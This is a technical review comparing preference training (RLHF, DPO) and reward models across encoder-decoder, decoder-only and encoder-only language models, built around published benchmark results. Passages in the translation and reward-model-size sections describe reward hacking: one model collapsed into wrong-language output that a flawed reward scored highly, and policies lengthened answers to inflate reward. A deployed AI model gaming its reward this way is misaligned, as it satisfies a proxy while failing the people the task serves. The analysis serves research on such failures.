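Zhang and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison when they converted Gemma 2 into encoder-decoder models and then gave them Gemma 2's SFT and RLHF training. The converted models had higher average benchmark scores than the originals, with 46.1 against 39.0 for the smaller model and 64.5 against 59.6 for the larger one.

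The gap between the converted models and the original Gemma 2 models is weak evidence that encoder-decoder models benefit more from RLHF. RLHF barely changed the converted models' scores, and the study gives no score for the original models between SFT and RLHF. Most of the gap was probably there before RLHF began.

### How the conversion works

Zhang and colleagues built an encoder-decoder model from two copies of Gemma 2's weights. In the encoder, they replaced the causal mask with a fully visible one. In the decoder, they kept the causal mask and added a cross-attention step to every layer. Gemma 2 has no cross-attention weights, so they initialised the new steps with its self-attention weights.

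Zhang and colleagues built three encoder-decoder models. The "2B-2B" and "9B-9B" models each have an encoder and decoder of equal size, while the "9B-2B" model pairs a large encoder with a small decoder. Because of this size difference, the 9B-2B model's cross-attention had to start from random values, so they trained only the cross-attention for the first 1,000 steps, then everything together.

Zhang and colleagues then pretrained the converted models on up to 2 trillion more tokens. For the main results, they cut each text in half, gave the first half to the encoder and trained the decoder to predict the second. They kept the knowledge distillation from Gemma 2's pretraining, in which a model learns from a teacher model's token probabilities as well as from the text. The 2B-2B and 9B-9B models performed as well as the originals after only tens of billions of tokens.

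Zhang and colleagues then applied SFT and RLHF with the same data and recipe as Gemma 2, except for the learning rate, which they tuned for the new architecture. This meets several of the conditions for a fair comparison: shared ancestry, the same SFT data and a learning rate suited to each model. But the 2B-2B and 9B-9B models have twice as many parameters as the originals, although they match them in computation.

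### Scores before and after RLHF

The table gives the average benchmark score at each stage. Zhang and colleagues pretrained the models at the four smallest sizes themselves, then converted them in the same way. These models had no RLHF stage.

| Size of each stack | Decoder-only, after SFT | Decoder-only, after RLHF | Encoder-decoder, after SFT | Encoder-decoder, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
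| 15 million | 6.2 | – | 9.8 | – |
| 57 million | 9.8 | – | 12.9 | – |
| 205 million | 12.9 | – | 17.5 | – |
| 780 million | 23.5 | – | 30.7 | – |
| 2B | not reported | 39.0 | 46.4 | 46.1 |
| 9B encoder, 2B decoder | – | – | 49.3 | 50.6 |
| 9B | not reported | 59.6 | 62.9 | 64.5 |

RLHF changed the encoder-decoder averages by −0.3, +1.3 and +1.6 points. To compare architectures, we'd need the same change for Gemma 2. Call the missing SFT-only score of Gemma 2 2B $s$. The difference between the two architectures' responses to RLHF is then

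$$(46.1-46.4)-(39.0-s)=s-39.3$$

The published numbers are consistent with $s$ being either 36 or 41. If it was 36, RLHF raised the decoder-only model's score by three points and did not raise the encoder-decoder model's. If it was 41, RLHF lowered the decoder-only model's score by two points and the encoder-decoder model's by almost nothing.

The smaller encoder-decoder model, with 780 million parameters per stack, led by 7.2 points after SFT alone, almost the same as 2B-2B's 7.1-point lead after RLHF. If the gap at 2B was also about 7.2 after SFT, then $s$ was about 39.2 and RLHF barely changed either model's average. This is a guess based on a different pair of models, but it fits the numbers better than a large RLHF effect does.

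Differences of about a point are hard to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues gave the 2B-2B encoder more attention heads by duplicating existing ones, the pretraining score rose by 0.5, but the score after instruction tuning fell by 2.9. Switching the conversion's pretraining objective to UL2, the mixed objective, lowered the 2B-2B score after SFT from 46.4 to 42.4. Both drops came from changes within the encoder-decoder family, and both were larger than the effect of RLHF in any of the three models.

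The average also doesn't show how much the results varied between tasks. After RLHF, 2B-2B scored 20.5 points higher than Gemma 2 2B on a multilingual test of school maths but 5.3 points lower on translation, a task long associated with encoder-decoder models.

A bigger problem is that these benchmarks test maths, coding, exam knowledge and translation. RLHF can change a model's tone, the length of its answers or how often it refuses without changing its maths score. Zhang and colleagues report no win rates from human or model judges, no reward scores and no refusal rates. Even if they had reported the SFT scores, the study would show only how RLHF affected capabilities in the two architectures.

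### Two-way reading or more parameters?

If the gap arises before RLHF, its cause still matters because it affects what kind of model enters preference training. One possible cause is the extra pretraining that the conversion required. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained the original Gemma 2 2B on another 6 trillion tokens. Its pretraining score rose from 47.9 to 48.6, compared with 49.7 for 2B-2B, so extra training could explain just over a third of the 1.8-point pretraining gap. They don't report how this model performed after SFT, where the gap is several times larger.

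Reading the prompt in both directions explains more. In another test, Zhang and colleagues kept the causal mask in the 2B-2B encoder. With the number of parameters unchanged, the mask alone lowered the pretraining score by 4.1 points and the instruction-tuned score by 4.7, from 46.4 to 41.7.

Zhang and colleagues report that even the causal version beats Gemma 2 2B after instruction tuning, by 41.7 to 39.0, and conclude that two-way reading isn't the only factor. But this comparison appears to mix training stages. The 41.7 seems to be an SFT score, since they measure its drop from the SFT score of 46.4, while Gemma's 39.0 comes after RLHF. If both models were compared at the same stage, the advantage might be larger or smaller than 2.7 points.

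Any remaining advantage could easily come from the doubled parameter count. Gemma 2 scores 39.0 with 2.0 billion parameters and 59.6 with 8.3 billion. If the score rises steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, a decoder-only Gemma with 4.0 billion parameters would score about 49, higher than the 46.1 of 2B-2B. A line through two points is crude evidence, but it suggests that encoder-decoder models have an advantage at equal computation that may disappear at equal size.

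An experiment that roughly matched parameters found a much smaller gap. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained encoder-decoder models (RedLLM) and decoder-only models (DecLLM) from scratch at five sizes, on the same 1.6 trillion tokens of text. At 8 billion parameters, DecLLM has 32 layers, while RedLLM has 14 in the encoder and 14 in the decoder. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on FLAN, a collection of more than 1,800 tasks written as instructions, but did no preference fine-tuning.

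They also fine-tuned a version of DecLLM with a fully visible mask over the input, which makes it a prefix language model. The scores below are averages over 13 tasks, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Parameters | RedLLM, before fine-tuning | DecLLM, before | RedLLM, after | DecLLM, after | DecLLM with two-way input, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 18.1 | 21.1 | 31.2 | 30.0 | 33.7 |
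| 1B | 18.8 | 24.4 | 48.6 | 43.7 | 50.1 |
| 2B | 19.4 | 26.3 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| 4B | 19.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B | 20.0 | 31.1 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 63.0 |

After fine-tuning, RedLLM and ordinary DecLLM score similarly, with RedLLM ahead at four of five sizes. DecLLM with the two-way mask beats both at every size, scoring 2.3 to 6.4 points above ordinary DecLLM, even though the mask was changed only at the fine-tuning stage. When the prompt includes worked examples, the gain is less reliable and becomes a small loss at 4 billion parameters. Still, these results and the causal-encoder test on Gemma suggest that much of the apparent encoder-decoder advantage comes from letting the prompt's tokens attend to each other in both directions, which a single stack can also do.

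RedLLM improved far more during fine-tuning than DecLLM, gaining about 40 points at 8 billion parameters compared with DecLLM's 27. The architectures therefore appeared to respond differently to supervised training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that DecLLM's early lead came mostly from its pretraining objective. DecLLM learned to continue text from any point, which resembles the tests, while RedLLM learned only to continue from the middle of a 2,048-token sequence. RedLLM also had half as many target tokens, 0.8 trillion against 1.6 trillion. On this account, fine-tuning brought out abilities that RedLLM already had but had not shown on the tests.

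The same thing could distort a comparison of preference training. Two models can have very different scores after pretraining and nearly equal ones after SFT, or the reverse. In the Gemma study, too, pretraining scores predicted instruction-tuned scores poorly among models of the same size, with an average rank correlation of 0.42 that was not statistically significant. Matching two models on pretraining scores therefore doesn't give them an equal start in DPO or RLHF, so their scores after SFT have to match as well.

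### T5Gemma 2

Google repeated the conversion with its newer Gemma 3 models. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) describes encoder-decoder models with stacks of 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, which can also process images. The decoder reads both the encoder's output and its own earlier tokens in a single attention step, which saves parameters and makes it more like an ordinary decoder-only model than the decoder in the earlier conversion was.

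These models had no preference fine-tuning. After pretraining, they had a short round of instruction tuning by distillation from a stronger model. The Gemma 3 models used for comparison also had distillation, but with much more computation, followed by reinforcement learning.

The encoder-decoder models mostly scored higher than their decoder-only Gemma 3 counterparts. On maths, science and code, the encoder-decoder model with 4-billion-parameter stacks averaged 63.1, against 60.9 for Gemma 3, and the one with 1-billion-parameter stacks averaged 50.0, against 33.1. On reasoning, the larger encoder-decoder model scored 37.7, against 35.1 for Gemma 3.

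An encoder-decoder model can therefore outscore its decoder-only relative on these benchmarks even when only the latter has had reinforcement learning. This makes it even harder to attribute the earlier gap between 2B-2B and Gemma 2 2B to RLHF. Zhang and colleagues believe full reinforcement learning would improve T5Gemma 2 considerably, but they didn't try it.

The pretrained T5Gemma 2 models have been released at all three sizes. Anyone with the hardware to fine-tune a small model could train Gemma 3 and T5Gemma 2 on the same SFT data, run DPO on both with the same preference pairs, and record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers during training. A third run, on Gemma 3 with a two-way attention mask over the prompt, would help separate the effect of the mask from that of the second stack.

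### Preference training on T5

Direct evidence, much of it from T5, shows that preference methods work on encoder-decoder models. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) introduced RL4LMs, a software library that applies the same reinforcement learning algorithms to decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and encoder-decoder models such as T5. The tasks include summarisation, translation, question answering and dialogue. The reward usually comes from an automatic quality measure rather than human raters, and training applies a KL penalty to each token.

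Ramamurthy and colleagues also introduced a variant of PPO called NLPO. At each step, it excludes tokens to which a recent copy of the policy assigns low probability, so the algorithm chooses from far fewer than the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. A 220-million-parameter model given supervised training and then NLPO outperformed a 3-billion-parameter model given only supervised training. This result compares training methods, so it does not show whether T5 responds to reinforcement learning differently from GPT-2.

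DPO also runs on T5 without modification. Al Nahian and Kavuluru (2024), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension with Encoder-Decoder Models Enhanced by Direct Preference Optimization*, used it to train models to answer questions about radiology reports by quoting the relevant passage. They had no human preference judgements. The chosen answer was always the correct passage from the dataset, and the rejected answer was a wrong one, which they obtained in two ways:

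- For the model-based pairs, they trained a model on half of the training questions, had it answer all of them, and collected its mistakes. They then repeated this with the other half.
- For the rule-based pairs, they damaged the correct answer, for example by cutting it short or adding neighbouring words, or replaced it with another passage from the same report.

The results on 894 test questions, measured by the overlap in words with the correct answer (F1), were modest but positive:

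| Model | After SFT | DPO, model-based pairs | DPO, rule-based pairs | DPO, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large (770 million parameters) | 71.1 | 71.6 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| T5-3B | 72.3 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| Flan-T5-3B | 76.4 | 77.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

Flan-T5-3B is a version of T5-3B already instruction-tuned on many tasks. The larger models gained more than T5-large, and the one that started weaker gained most. On the stricter measure of exact matches, however, DPO with model-based pairs gave T5-3B seven more correct answers and Flan-T5-3B seven fewer. Al Nahian and Kavuluru also tried three related losses, IPO, KTO and RSO. They judged DPO the best, but all four were within a point of one another in F1 on the test set, and RSO beat DPO by 0.02 on T5-3B.

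Razin and colleagues linked likelihood displacement to similar hidden states in the preferred and rejected answers. The radiology experiments are relevant because many rejected answers differed from the correct one by only a few words. Keeping these near misses gave better results than removing them, even with the same number of training pairs.

This doesn't contradict the theory, because similarly worded text can have different hidden states, and a model's best answer can remain correct while its probability falls. Al Nahian and Kavuluru report only the quality of the answers, so their results don't show whether displacement occurred. They also didn't train a decoder-only model on the same pairs.

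### Translation

Machine translation is one of the few fields where researchers still use both architectures for the same task. It also provides the only side-by-side comparison in this report of the two under the same reward-based training. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B, a decoder-only model, and NLLB-200-1.3B, an encoder-decoder model built to translate between 200 languages.

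The reward came from a quality estimation model, which was trained on human ratings to score a translation without a reference translation. The translation model generated eight candidates for each source sentence, and He and colleagues fine-tuned it on the candidate with the highest score. This method, called RAFT, has no rejected answer in its loss and no KL penalty.

The experiments used three quality estimation models as the reward, on language pairs with plenty of training data (English paired with German and Chinese) and pairs with little (Ukrainian paired with English and Czech). The table shows the change in BLEURT, a separate automatic measure that agrees well with human judgement. The last two columns are for a version of RAFT that also rejects any candidate in the wrong language or of implausible length.

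| Training data | Reward model | LLaMA-2-7B | NLLB-1.3B | LLaMA-2-7B, with rule | NLLB-1.3B, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | COMET-QE-DA | +2.1 | +0.5 | +2.7 | +1.9 |
| Plenty | COMET-QE-MQM | +2.9 | +7.7 | +3.3 | +8.2 |
| Plenty | UniTE-MUP | +1.8 | −0.2 | +2.5 | −0.7 |
| Little | COMET-QE-DA | +11.0 | −18.0 | +10.9 | +6.6 |
| Little | COMET-QE-MQM | +2.9 | −7.5 | +6.2 | +6.2 |
| Little | UniTE-MUP | +10.0 | −19.2 | +10.4 | +6.4 |

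Without the rule, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on the language pairs with little data. With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, LLaMA-2 rose from 58.6 to 69.6 and NLLB fell from 59.4 to 41.4. This looks like a large difference between architectures.

The cause was a flaw in the reward. In one example, COMET-QE-DA scored a correct English translation at 2.84, a rambling one that added drinking advice at 5.60, and a translation into German instead of English at 4.58. He and colleagues found that the collapsed model's output was often in the wrong language. Once they rejected such candidates, NLLB improved by 6.6 points instead of losing 18.

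The reward rose while translation quality fell in three of the four combinations of model and data level trained on COMET-QE-DA, so this must have happened with LLaMA-2 at least once. Choosing a checkpoint from before the decline could still give a good final score.

The two models also differed in size, pretraining and fine-tuning settings. LLaMA-2 has more than five times as many parameters and learned mainly from English text, while NLLB learned to translate. He and colleagues trained NLLB with ten times the learning rate and for twice as many rounds, which gave it much more opportunity to exploit the reward. Size alone may matter a good deal. Among NLLB models of 600 million, 1.3 billion and 3.3 billion parameters, the larger ones gained more from the same training. The direction of the difference between LLaMA-2 and NLLB also reversed with COMET-QE-MQM on the language pairs with plenty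 of data, so these results are weak evidence for any effect of architecture.

An even smaller encoder-decoder model did well under DPO. In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024) trained a 500-million-parameter model that translates from English into 30 languages. In each of five rounds, they took 8,000 English sentences, sampled 64 translations of each and scored them with another quality estimation model, CometKiwi. The highest-scoring translation became the chosen answer, and a random lower-scoring one became the rejected answer. They then ran ordinary DPO with $\beta=0.5$ and sampled the next round's pairs from the updated model.

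Uhlig and colleagues trained on only five languages (Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish), but scores on BLEURT, a metric not used in training, improved in all 30 languages. On a 0-to-1 scale, the average rose by 0.015 in the five training languages and by 0.018 in the other 25. Professional translators then checked 100 sentences each in Japanese and Lithuanian, two of the other 25. The weighted error score per sentence fell from 6.3 to 5.2 in Japanese and from 6.4 to 5.0 in Lithuanian.

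Some improvements were specific to Latvian, which wasn't in the DPO data. Latvian normally respells foreign names, and the model began to do this consistently, for example turning "Carolyn Wilson" into "Karolīna Vilsona". It can't have learned this rule from the five languages in the DPO data. Uhlig and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned both to respell names and to leave them unchanged, from translations of mixed quality, and that DPO shifted it towards respelling, which is more common in better translations.

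The gains came with a worse fit to the original training data. Uhlig and colleagues measured this on a separate 1.3-billion-parameter encoder-decoder model because they had no access to the first model's training data. The second model's perplexity on its own training data rose from 7.2 to 9.4 after the same procedure. They take this as a sign that the training data was a poor match for what people want from a translation.

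Uhlig and colleagues' results don't show whether the encoder was responsible for the spread to other languages. It could have been, because every source sentence was in English. The encoder therefore did much the same job whatever the target language, and any improvement in how it processes English could help all 30. But a decoder-only model also uses the same weights for every language, so its improvements might spread too. Testing the encoder's role would require a decoder-only model trained on the same five languages, which the study didn't include.

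## Does the architecture of the reward model matter?

A reward model doesn't need the same architecture as the policy. On a standard test of reward models, encoder-only models with 400 million parameters did almost as well as a decoder-only model with 70 billion, but the models differed in much more than architecture. In better-controlled experiments, reward models with identical architectures differed by several points depending on how their base models had been trained, and by even more depending on how the score was computed.

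### How each architecture produces a score

In a decoder-only model, developers usually put a linear head on the last token. *CRISP* (2026) describes two recent reward models of this kind, built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The score is

$$r(x,y)=w^{\top}h_{\text{last}}+b$$

where $h_{\text{last}}$ is the hidden state at the last real token, ignoring padding. The head's parameters $w$ and $b$ start at random values, and training updates them together with the rest of the network.

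Under a causal mask, the last token's vector is the natural one to compute the reward from, because only the last token can attend to the whole text. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this vector as a representation of the prompt and answer together.

In an encoder-only model, every position can attend to the whole text, so developers have more options. They can put a head on the special classification token or on the average of all the hidden states (*mean pooling*), or they can do without a head. BERT-style models learn in pretraining to fill in masked words, so the input can end with a sentence such as "The better option is choice", followed by a blank. The model's probabilities for "0" and "1" in the blank give its preference.

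In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder can process a prompt and its answer, and the decoder can generate a label. SteamSHP, a preference model that Stanford researchers built on Flan-T5, takes a prompt with two answers and generates "A" or "B". Developers can also use a decoder-only model this way, by asking it whether an answer is good and using the probability of "Yes" as the score.

### Does reading in both directions help?

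A policy needs a causal mask because later tokens don't exist when it generates the earlier ones. A reward model gets the complete answer, so the mask only restricts it. Suppose a maths solution starts from an assumption that a later line contradicts. In a decoder-only model, the vectors for the opening line can't reflect the contradiction. The vectors for later tokens can still encode it and pass it on to the last token, but the network has fewer ways to use it.

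The measured benefit is small. Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 with both masks on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The average scores were:

| Model | Mask | Mean pooling | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | causal | 84.5 | 88.6 |
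| Gemma 2 2B | two-way | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | causal | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | two-way | 89.7 | 90.9 |

When the score was taken from the last token, the two-way mask added half a point at both sizes. The choice of pooling mattered much more under the causal mask, where averaging includes early tokens whose representations reflect little of the text. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, mean pooling lowered the causal 2B model's accuracy from 86.6 to 61.0. A comparison that used the same pooling for both masks could therefore understate how well either one performs.

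Gemma 2 was pretrained with a causal mask, so this experiment may understate what a model gains from reading in both directions from the start. Comparisons with T5, whose encoder was pretrained to read in both directions, are mixed. T5's 1.5-billion-parameter encoder scored 90.1 on GLUE, slightly more than Gemma 2 2B. But Gemma 2 2B was better at ranking search results, which is closer to what a reward model does. It scored 0.446 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.436 for a T5-based ranker the same size as that encoder.

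### Tiny Reward Models

*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on encoder-only reward models. Pan fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent encoder-only model, at 150 million and 400 million parameters, and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Random guessing would get 50%.

Pan tried three ways of turning ModernBERT into a reward model. The first was the conventional classification head on pooled hidden states. The second labelled every token of an answer as coming from a chosen or a rejected answer. The third, the fill-in-the-blank format, did better than both. Its input contains an instruction, both answers and the unfinished sentence about the better option, and training raises the probability of the correct number in the blank.

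Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning (maths and code) and safety (mainly whether to refuse a request), and also one model on all three domains together:

| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, three specialists | 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| ModernBERT-large, one model | 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
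| ModernBERT-base, three specialists | 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM (decoder-only) | 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (encoder-only) | 400M | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not public | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

The large reasoning specialist narrowly beat a model 175 times its size. But the specialists had both answers in the input, whereas the official RewardBench procedure scores each answer separately. Comparing two solutions side by side is easier, because the model can look for the step where they differ and doesn't need a consistent scale across answers. Pan acknowledges that the results aren't directly comparable.

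The format also limits what the models can be used for. RLHF needs a score for each answer, which a model that only compares pairs doesn't directly provide. Comparing every pair among 16 candidate answers takes 120 runs, while an ordinary reward model can score all the answers in 16.

Using specialists is another large confound. The single all-domain model scored 10.8 points lower than the specialists, more than twice the gap between the specialists and the 70-billion-parameter model. It scored lower than even the 150-million-parameter specialists, though those have 450 million parameters in total. Pan also tried to merge the specialists by averaging their weights, but the merged model didn't do well in every domain. A developer using the specialists would have to know which domain each prompt belonged to.

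The training recipe changed too. Pan froze the lower layers in some runs and used DoRA, a method that trains a small low-rank update instead of all the weights. DoRA gave the best reasoning scores, but Pan left testing each technique separately to future work. Extra training on conversations raised the chat score from 78.8 to 83.9, so part of the chat deficit came from the data.

DeBERTa also reads in both directions and has 400 million parameters, but it scored below chance on reasoning. The 70-billion-parameter model wasn't a particularly strong baseline. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a decoder-only model with 8 billion parameters, at 96.7 on reasoning and 92.7 on safety. So Pan's results show that a small encoder can judge answers well within a known domain, but not that an encoder is better than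 a decoder-only model of the same size. Testing that would require training a decoder-only model with about 400 million parameters on the same pairs, with both answers in the prompt.

### How much comes from the base model?

Even reward models with the same architecture can differ a lot. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models, all dense and decoder-only, to test *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench. In most of the benchmark's six domains, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

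The table shows the best result for each base model when trained on the same two preference datasets, about 350,000 pairs in all. Tulu 3 is a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1.

| Base model | Average | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 68.7 | 62.8 | 86.0 |
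| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B after SFT | 72.2 | 67.8 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 76.1 | 69.9 | 88.4 |

The first four reward models share the same architecture, pretraining and preference data, yet their average scores span 7.9 points. The only planned difference is any training the base model received between pretraining and reward-model training. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added only 3.3 points for Llama Instruct and 4.0 for Tulu after SFT, although Malik and colleagues tried fewer training settings at the larger size.

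The reward models also kept strengths from their base models. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is good at maths, and the reward model built on it beat both 70-billion-parameter models at maths. If an MoE reward model beat a dense one by five points, the difference could easily come from the base models' earlier training.

### Mixture-of-experts reward models

There is little direct evidence on MoE reward models. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model with about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters active, to evaluate the answers in RewardBench 2. With a single overall judgement per answer, the model scored 66.3. Adding scores from a prompt-specific rubric raised this to 76.5. The weights were the same in both cases, so the ten-point gain came from the scoring procedure. Results from one MoE evaluator also can't isolate the effect of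 routing.

The term "mixture of experts" does not always describe a reward model's underlying network. In ArmoRM, a well-known reward model built on the dense Llama 3 8B, the term refers to a small component that weights separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness.

Expert routing could plausibly affect the score from a linear head, which depends on a single hidden state. If two nearly identical answers are routed to different experts at the last token, their scores could differ for reasons unrelated to quality. One could test this by paraphrasing answers and recording both the scores and the experts selected.

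### When the reward model and the policy have different origins

A reward model can score well on a benchmark and still work poorly in RLHF. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks one of 16 answers generated by a policy whose weights stay fixed.

These seven reward models had the same learning rate and one pass over their data. The last two columns are averages over different sets of tasks, so only numbers within a column are comparable:

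| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 60.3 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
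| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 58.5 | 49.2 |

The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. Reward models built on Tulu and trained on Tulu's preference data, with or without Skywork's, raised its score to about 60. The Llama-based reward models had higher benchmark scores and were better at picking from 16 answers, but in PPO they raised the policy's score by between 0.4 and 2.3 points. Lowering the KL penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap.

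Malik and colleagues advise using a reward model from the same lineage as the policy. Lineage is narrower than architecture here, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct count as different lineages even though both come from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. The PPO tests excluded Qwen-based reward models because it is complicated to implement a reward model whose tokeniser differs from the policy's, so they don't show what happens when the reward model and policy have different architectures. Still, replacing a policy's usual reward model with an encoder-only one could hurt performance because the lineage changes, regardless of any effect of the encoder.

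The cause of the drop is unclear. The 16 candidate answers came from the same Tulu model that PPO started from, and the Llama-based reward models chose well among them, so they could evidently judge its writing. The problem may arise later, as training changes what the policy writes. In a separate test, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, so PPO might have pushed the Tulu policy towards writing more like Llama, but they didn't test that.

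Reward model size matters in RLHF too. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters under one RLHF recipe. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest model, but answer lengths were much more stable with the largest. RewardBench scores were a useful guide but didn't always predict the result. Pan's encoders are far smaller than any of these models, and a good RewardBench score doesn't show that they would remain reliable when a policy is trained against them.

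### Explicit and implicit rewards

DPO's implicit reward lets the trained policy also serve as a reward model. The policy needs no reward head, and people use it to label new preference pairs. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes how researchers also split the implicit reward into rewards for individual tokens or reasoning steps. An ordinary encoder-only model can't provide this implicit reward, because it assigns no left-to-right probability to an answer.

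Studies disagree on how good implicit rewards are. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that implicit rewards fit the training data about as well as explicit ones. But on five test sets that differed from the training data, implicit rewards were 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. To find out why, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both types from the same network, with the same data and Bradley-Terry loss, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

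Their analysis asks how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other answer. To keep it tractable, they hold the hidden states fixed and train only the output layer. For an explicit reward model with learning rate $\eta$, the change is

$$\Delta r=\eta\,g\,\big\langle \bar h,\;h_w-h_l\big\rangle$$

where $\bar h$, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the final hidden states of the other answer, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, and $g$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ordering. The wording matters only through the hidden states, which tend to be similar for answers with similar meanings.

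Suppose the chosen answer is "Yes" and the rejected one is "No", and only one dimension matters, with "Yes" at $+1$, "Sure" at $+0.9$, "Nope" at $-0.8$ and "No" at $-1$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $g=0.5$, one step changes the explicit reward of "Sure" by $+0.09$ and that of "Nope" by $-0.08$. Training on "Yes" and "No" therefore raises the reward of "Sure" relative to "Nope", even though neither was in the training pair.

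For the implicit reward, the same step changes the output embeddings of "Yes" and "No" but not those of "Sure" and "Nope", so the difference between the rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" stays at zero. Razin and colleagues prove that, for single-token answers, the implicit reward model is no better than chance on words absent from the training answers. With longer answers it can do worse, because a step that raises the reward of the chosen answer can lower that of a paraphrase.

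Razin and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment. They wrote four answers expressing agreement with a statement and four expressing disagreement, and trained both types of reward model to prefer agreement. On paraphrases of these answers, the explicit models ranked 100% of pairs correctly and the implicit ones about 2%. Using the probability of "Yes" as the score worked as well as a linear head. The weakness therefore comes from using the probability of the answer itself, and encoder-decoder models that generate a label may well avoid it.

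An older explanation was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. The implicit reward model was 99.3% accurate on new examples and the explicit one 98.0%, even though the implicit model couldn't generate a single correct route.

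On ordinary preference data, the results depended on how the test differed from the training data. These are averages over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
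| Maths | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths with different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row runs the other way: after training on chat, the implicit reward was ten points better on maths and code. This helps explain a result that seems to contradict the rest. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, found DPO models ahead of explicit reward models trained on the same preference data. Their benchmark pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones, in short, detailed and formatted versions, so that a longer or tidier answer is often the wrong one. They tested released models from the Tulu 2.5 series:

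| Preference data | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, without the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

Maths and code make up half of the RM-Bench average, while three of the four training datasets consist mainly of general conversations. For models trained on those three, much of the benchmark therefore tests a shift from chat to maths and code. Razin and colleagues also found implicit rewards ahead under that kind of shift. Both results can hold, because implicit rewards generalise poorly to new wording but can generalise better to a new subject. This doesn't explain why DPO's lead was larger on StackExchange than on HH-RLHF, since StackExchange contains a lot of programming and the shift should be smaller. Splitting the comparison by subject for each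 dataset would test the explanation better.

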